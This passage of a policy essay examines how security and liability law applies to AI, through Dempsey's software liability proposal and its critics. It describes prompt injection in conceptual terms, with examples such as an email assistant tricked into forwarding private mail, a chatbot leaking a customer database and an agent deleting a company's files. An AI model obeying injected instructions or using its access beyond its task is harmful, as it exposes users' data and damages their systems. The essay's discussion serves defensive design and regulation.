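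The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come closer to what Dempsey wanted. Since 2023 a federal statute has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a procedure for coordinated disclosure, and a list of software components. The statute covers an AI-enabled scanner if it can connect to the internet. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats a manufacturer should address. The guidance would not be binding even in final form, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the FDA reviews a device's security before the device reaches the market.

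The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

In 2026, federal banking regulators excluded agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions on a user's behalf, from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. State attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Banks must still follow federal information security standards, so an examiner can ask what an AI agent is allowed to do with customers' accounts. But the bank has no official guidance on what a good answer would be, and its lawyers can cite the exclusion as a sign that nobody expected one.

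### Who checks

Dempsey argues that a security rule is worth little unless somebody enforces it. His three-part series on enforcement covers cybersecurity in general, but its evidence is also relevant to AI. *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* (Dempsey, 2023) begins with companies that attest to their own compliance. Defence contractors had to certify that they met a federal security standard or had a plan to meet it. When the Defense Department's inspector general examined ten of them in 2019, seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, a second login step that the standard requires.

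Outside auditors did not do much better. Dempsey notes that a unit of Ernst & Young certified the credit bureau Equifax every year from 2011 and withdrew the certificate only after the large data breach of 2017. Auditors have reason to be lenient when the client chooses and pays them, and research Dempsey cites found that this bias is stronger where the standard is ambiguous. This is a concern for audits of AI security, because judging whether a model is robust enough leaves far more room for leniency than checking whether a login has a second step.

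Dempsey therefore wants government inspection, which already exists in some industries. The federal regulator of national banks examines each bank, including its cybersecurity, every 12 to 18 months, and regional bodies audit about 1,400 organisations in the power industry. Inspection can fail, as it did at Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of unauthorised accounts while federal examiners were on site all year round. Dempsey also concedes that agencies will struggle to find competent inspectors, but he thinks they should start anyway. The shortage is probably worse for AI, because an inspector would need to know how to attack a model as well as how to read a security plan.

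Enforcement may soon weaken. On November 13, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient with victims of AI-powered cyberattacks for at least 12 months, so that companies would keep reporting incidents. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, finds this sensible in the short term because settings that were adequate last year may not be adequate now. The leniency is for attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI, but one incident can be both. If a criminal's AI agent tricks a hospital's AI assistant into releasing records, the hospital could ask for leniency even if it had given the assistant far too much access.

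### What an AI security law looks like

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, two years before Dempsey expressed doubts about what a separate AI security law would contain. The proposal had an article on security that named data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models. These laws impose the following security duties.

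| | EU AI Act, Article 15 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers of AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medical devices | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models; most security duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue |
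| Attacks or assets named | Data poisoning, poisoned components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased model weights | Much as in California |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days (under Article 73) | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
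| Start | August 2026 in the original act; December 2027 or August 2028 under the delay the Commission proposed in 2025 | August 2025, with EU enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The clearest new duty needed is to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. American security law mostly protects personal data and essential services, and weights are neither. A developer could sue a thief for taking a trade secret, but no general rule required it to guard the weights for the sake of the people a thief might harm. In January 2025, the Commerce Department tried to fill part of this gap by using existing law to issue export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but it announced in May that it would not enforce them.

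California requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights, and it can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign government without having to report it as one. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter, since it calls for companies to report a serious breach, including theft of weights, within five days.

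In his enforcement series, Dempsey also warns against letting companies write their own standards. He expects some firms with such an open-ended duty to play down their weaknesses and plan for whatever costs least. But he thinks self-certification may work where insiders have a strong incentive to report violations, as under the False Claims Act, which gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from government contractors. California protects whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation but does not pay them.

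Article 15 adds less. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A thorough risk assessment under the Coast Guard's rules should find the same weaknesses. Article 15 also names specific attacks, which helps assessors who have never heard of data poisoning, but official guidance could do that too. More importantly, Article 15 puts the duty on the developer, while most American sector rules put it on the deployer, who often cannot see how the model was trained. The EU partly treats this duty as ordinary product security, since under its Cyber Resilience Act a product that meets the general security requirements for digital products can also count as meeting Article 15's security requirements.

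### Separate rules or extended ones

Extending existing rules has practical advantages. The agencies already have inspectors, penalties and some knowledge of the industry, and a bank can run one security programme instead of two. A sector rule also covers small models. The model that sets chlorine doses would fall far below the thresholds in California and New York, although an attack on it could poison a town. Most attackers still get in through ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords, and a water system that has them needs a rule about passwords first. Dempsey's amendments would cover both the passwords and the model.

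One argument for separate AI rules is that sector rules may not reach developers. A company that trains a general-purpose model may supply hospitals, banks and ports without belonging to any of those industries, so extending each sector's rule would put many duties on its customers and perhaps none on the company itself. Separate law can also fill gaps that Congress has left open for years. In Europe, the chlorine model would probably count as high-risk because the AI Act covers safety components in the water supply, and its developer would have to secure it even if the water industry had no cybersecurity rule. The American water industry has been waiting since 2023 for an amendment that Dempsey thinks would take only a few words.

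Each argument is right about a different kind of company. Dempsey's doubt about a separate AI security law still holds for deployers such as banks and ports, because the law would mostly repeat duties they already have or that a short amendment could create. The doubt no longer holds for developers of frontier models, because such a law now exists and protects something that cybersecurity law had largely ignored.

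New York has combined the two approaches. Amendments to the RAISE Act give DFS power to make rules for large frontier developers, even those outside Part 500, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). A new unit under the state's attorney general will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes letting states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. DFS has supervised banks' cybersecurity for years, so it has more experience than a new AI agency would, but it has never had to judge whether a developer's model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

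## Dempsey's standard for secure software and how far it fits AI

A regulator or court with authority over an insecure AI system still has to decide how secure the system should have been. Dempsey proposed an answer for software in general in *Standards for Software Liability*, which Lawfare published in January 2024. In March 2023, President Biden's cybersecurity strategy had called for a law that would make software companies liable for insecure products. The idea behind it, often called secure by design, is that companies should build security into their products so that the burden does not fall on users. Dempsey asked which flaws companies should be liable for.

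### How buggy is too buggy

Dempsey does not expect software to be perfectly secure, just as nobody expects a car to be perfectly safe, so the law needs a way to tell whether software is secure enough. In a podcast interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he went through the existing theories of liability and found that none of them provides one.

Under warranty law, a seller implicitly promises that goods are "merchantable", which roughly means that nothing significant is wrong with them. Software companies avoid this warranty by licensing their products instead of selling them, and by disclaiming it. Congress could stop both practices, but courts would still have to decide what merchantable software is, just as in a negligence case they would have to decide what a reasonable developer does. In a product liability case, a jury would decide whether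 the developer had rejected a safer design that was reasonably available. Juries answer yes or no and set a sum of money without giving reasons, so other developers learn little from the verdict.

Courts could settle the matter gradually, as they tried to do for cars before federal safety standards. That took decades, and Dempsey thinks software security is too urgent to wait. The delay would be worse for AI, because a ruling on one model might arrive after everyone had stopped using it.

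### The floor and the safe harbor

Dempsey starts with the product rather than how the company made it, an approach he credits to the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky. Most official guidance on secure software starts with the development process. Under the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, developers identify their risks, choose suitable controls and keep records. A developer that underestimates its risks can choose weak controls and still follow every step. Safety rules for other products are more concrete. A lawnmower, for example, must have a control that stops the blade within three seconds.

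The product floor is a list of weaknesses that software must not contain. Dempsey would draw it from MITRE's catalogue of common weaknesses, which had 934 entries at the time. A weakness here is a type of mistake that can cause vulnerabilities in many products. CISA would consult the public and choose weaknesses concrete enough for a court to apply, perhaps two or three dozen, perhaps a hundred. Default passwords are an obvious candidate. Another is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and an attacker uses the excess to run malicious code. If an attacker exploited a listed weakness and caused harm, the developer would be liable almost automatically.

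No list can cover every flaw, so Dempsey would treat the unlisted ones as product liability law treats design defects. The injured customer would have to show that the developer could have chosen a safer design without much extra cost. Courts would decide this case by case. This would create the uncertainty that Dempsey complains about, but he sees no alternative.

The safe harbor is meant to limit that uncertainty. A developer that had followed specified practices would not be liable for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor, but would still be liable for any weakness on the list. The practices might include fuzz testing (feeding a program random inputs to see what breaks) and keeping an inventory of all components that came from others. Dempsey admits that nobody has yet written practices precise enough for this. He would let CISA or the software profession draft them, and a government agency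 would make the final decision.

He would also allow claims only where an attacker had exploited the flaw and caused damage, to discourage people from hunting for flaws just to sue. Schneier (2024) supported the plan in *On Software Liabilities*, noting that restaurants are responsible for food safety even though no restaurant can prevent every problem.

### Weaknesses that keep coming back

Dempsey (2025), in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, cites MITRE's yearly ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses to support the idea of a floor. Twenty-one of the weaknesses on the 2024 list were also on the 2023 list, and 15 weaknesses appeared on every list from 2019 to 2023.

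These figures are good evidence against the complaint that software changes too fast for a legal list. If a regulator had adopted the 2019 ranking as law, at least 15 of its 25 entries would still have been among the most dangerous in 2023. But the figures don't show that the weaknesses are easy to avoid. A weakness may return every year because companies neglect it, as Dempsey believes, or because careful programmers keep making the same mistake. The figures also don't show whether software is getting safer, since one type of flaw could become half as common and keep its rank if the others declined too.

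Steven Lipner, who created Microsoft's secure development process and heads the industry non-profit SAFECode, gives more weight to the difficulty. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) points out that programmers have known about buffer overflows for decades and that even the best detection tools raise false alarms and miss real errors. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, Jeff Williams, who helped create another well-known list of software flaws, objected that every type of flaw ranges from obvious to extremely complex cases.

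Dempsey's 2025 article contains a good reply, although it names neither critic. In it, Dempsey asks whether a readily available technique would have eliminated the entire class of flaw. If so, it doesn't matter how obscure the individual mistake was. For example, Android 13 included 1.5 million lines of new code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows, and that code had no such flaws. The reply is weaker for old code. Google still uses hundreds of millions of lines in older languages, and Dempsey accepts that rewriting all of it is unrealistic. He would encourage partial protections for that code.

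### Attestation for government software

Because the Biden administration never put forward a liability bill, Dempsey also proposed a smaller step that used the government's power as a customer. Under a 2021 executive order, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to sign an attestation that they followed certain development practices. The requirement took effect for critical software in June 2024, with other software to follow that September.

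In *Making Attestation Work for Software Security* (2024), Dempsey, Lipner and Lewis proposed improvements to this system, though these still concerned the development process. The official form left out important parts of NIST's framework, such as threat modelling, in which developers work out how someone might attack their design. A company that could not attest to a practice could submit a plan instead, with no deadline for adopting the practice. Dempsey and his co-authors wanted suppliers to attest to every applicable practice and publish the details, with penalties such as a ban on federal sales.

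In February 2025 Dempsey went further and proposed that suppliers attest to the product itself. They would state that their software has no default passwords, does not insert users' text into database queries and contains no flaws that attackers are already known to exploit. A supplier would be liable if its software had a listed weakness that an available technique could have eliminated. Dempsey repeated the proposal that July, noting that under the existing system suppliers attested that their own programmers used multifactor authentication but did not have to say whether the finished software offered it to customers.

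Trump's June 2025 order kept the attestation requirement. It dropped Biden's plans to make suppliers submit machine-readable attestations and supporting documents, and to have CISA verify that the forms were complete. Dempsey thought this was a small loss, since the documents would only have provided more evidence about the process.

On January 23, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended the government-wide requirement. OMB said the old rules had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The form became optional, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains, and each agency now sets its own terms. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) still lists NIST's framework among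 the resources for agencies.

Dempsey had made much the same criticism, but he wanted to replace the old requirement with a stricter one, while OMB left the matter to the agencies. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner regretted the loss of a single standard because suppliers may now have to prepare different paperwork for each agency. But an agency could now put Dempsey's product attestation into its own contracts, including contracts for AI.

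### SQL injection and prompt injection

Dempsey does not apply his test to prompt injection. Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack he discusses, shows how the test would work for AI.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a query by inserting whatever a customer types into the box for an order number. An attacker types a fragment of SQL instead, and the database runs it and returns every customer's records. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever the attacker types, so SQL injection clearly belongs on the floor.

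In both SQL injection and prompt injection, a system treats data as instructions. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without his surname, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two is dangerous. A language model cannot separate data from instructions as a database does, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data, train the model to prioritize its instructions, or scan for suspicious messages. These methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but none rules it out, and an attacker can rephrase a blocked message in endless ways. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

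If he is right, prompt injection does not belong on Dempsey's floor, because no available technique eliminates it. If researchers found a reliable defence, regulators could add prompt injection to the floor through a form of software liability that The Record has described. Companies would get a deadline to adopt practices that eliminate a whole category of flaws, and would become liable if they missed it.

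In the meantime, David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attacker can fool the model. Ordinary code outside the model should limit what it can do. He endorses a simple rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under that rule, an email assistant reading a stranger's message could not forward private mail, even if the message caused it to try.

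That rule should not be part of the floor, although it is concrete enough, because it would outlaw an assistant that reads incoming invitations and adds them to its owner's calendar. Tasks like that are a large part of why people want an assistant. The rule works better as evidence in the case-by-case test, where a court could ask whether the product could have done its job with less access. The retailer's chatbot could have done so at little cost, so a software supplier that had sold it with built-in access to the whole customer database would probably be liable.

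The safe harbor is harder to adapt to AI. Dempsey designed it for flaws that are hard to detect, whereas prompt injection is easy to detect but hard to remove. A developer could follow every specified practice and still release a model it knew was vulnerable. It is unclear whether Dempsey would protect that developer. A sensible version would protect the developer only if it had also limited the model's access and told customers about the remaining risk.

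### What the floor would cover in an AI product

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and the floor would apply to that part as usual. The table extends Dempsey's test to a typical chatbot.

| Weakness | Can an available technique eliminate it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Default administrator password | Yes | Floor |
| User's text inserted into an SQL query | Yes | Floor |
| Open-source component with a flaw that attackers already exploit | Yes, if a fix exists | Floor |
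| Web page that runs malicious code contained in the model's answer | Yes, almost entirely | Floor, if the rule covers text from the model |
| Prompt injection | No | Case by case |
| Evasion or data poisoning | Not in general | Case by case |

The rule about malicious code in the model's answer would need careful wording. Dempsey's list for government suppliers refers to "user-provided input". If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a model write malicious text, the rest of the program receives that text from the model, and the supplier could argue that no user provided it. A floor for AI products should therefore require suppliers to treat all model output as untrusted.

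Even that would not cover a tool that turns a manager's question about sales into a database query. Parameterised queries don't help when the model writes the command itself. The developer has to restrict what the tool's database account can do, for example by letting it read sales figures but not change them or see customers' addresses.

### Lipner's alternative to lawsuits

Lipner doubts that either half of Dempsey's proposal would work. He thinks a floor clear enough to apply everywhere would be so low that software could meet it and still be "woefully vulnerable", and that a safe harbor precise enough for a court would soon be out of date. Dempsey had praised a detailed Microsoft guide from 2011, but Lipner points out that its list of 32 memory errors was for one tool from 2008 and is of little value to companies that use other tools. He also expects claimants to present every new flaw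 as proof that a company had not followed the required practices, so companies would spend money on lawyers instead of security.

He would instead make suppliers publish their development practices in detail, so that customers and researchers could compare them. The government would audit suppliers whose products showed a pattern of flaws, and punish false attestations.

Lipner's criticisms apply even more strongly to AI. A chatbot could meet the whole floor and still leak its database through prompt injection. Methods for testing and defending models are also newer and less settled than those for ordinary code. When nobody can remove a flaw, customers have to decide how much access to give the model, and it helps if suppliers publish their practices. But Lipner's plan relied on the federal attestation requirement, which OMB has since dropped. Some state laws cover the largest AI developers,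 but few other suppliers now have to publish anything similar.

Dempsey answers that a good process does not guarantee a secure product. He says Microsoft probably follows the most robust development practices in the industry, yet its monthly update in May 2025 dealt with 70 vulnerabilities, five of which attackers were already exploiting. The example is a fair argument against relying on process alone, but it also supports Lipner, because if the best process leaves so many flaws, companies may be unable to avoid a great deal of liability. Dempsey leaves out the number that matters, which is how many of the 70 came from weaknesses that an available technique would have eliminated.

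### Ruinous damages and the limits of "vulnerability"

Micah Musser, lead author on the 2023 workshop report, worries about what happens after a company is found liable. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) notes that every customer receives the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. The losses then spread to people who never bought the software. A few companies often dominate a market, and bankrupting one could leave everyone less secure. All of this applies to AI, where many products depend on a few models.

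Capping damages is difficult. A congressional commission proposed a limit of 15 percent of a developer's annual revenue but didn't make clear whether it applied to each claimant or to all of them together. Suppose an AI developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and 1,000 business customers, each of which loses $5 million through the same flaw, for a total loss of $5 billion. If the cap applies to each customer, it is $300 million per claim, far more than any customer lost, so it makes no difference. If it applies to all of them together, the first 60 customers to win in full use up the $300 million and the other 940 get nothing, so every customer has a reason to sue quickly.

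Musser suggests letting the developer move all the claims into a single class action, where a court would divide a limited fund among everyone harmed. Another option is to start with products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, where flaws can injure people but mass losses are less likely. Dempsey agrees that liability should not be unlimited, but the limits he describes mostly determine when a company has to pay, not how much. The safe harbor would not help an AI developer that had overlooked even one weakness on the list.

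Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*, also objects to making liability depend on whether a flaw is a vulnerability. He compares two incidents that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017, Russian state-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, and the company almost certainly could not have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update, apparently without proper testing, that disabled computers around the world. Most liability proposals could hold the Ukrainian company liable but not CrowdStrike, because no attacker exploited CrowdStrike's mistake. Dempsey's safe harbor might protect the Ukrainian company if it had followed good practices, but his proposal would not make CrowdStrike liable.

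Musser says that a liability law for software would also apply to AI developers. The distinction he criticises is especially awkward for AI agents. Suppose an agent deletes a company's files. If an attacker's hidden instruction caused the deletion, the company might have a claim under Dempsey's proposal. If the agent misunderstood its task, the company would have no claim, even though the same excessive access made the deletion possible in both cases. The company may not even be able to tell which happened.

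Musser would limit liability according to who suffers the harm. Developers would owe a duty similar to a lawyer's or an accountant's, covering all kinds of bugs, but only to customers with a contract or something close to one. The company that lost its files could then sue the agent's developer whatever the cause, but the shoppers whose records leaked through the retailer's chatbot could not sue the model's developer, because they had no dealings with that developer.
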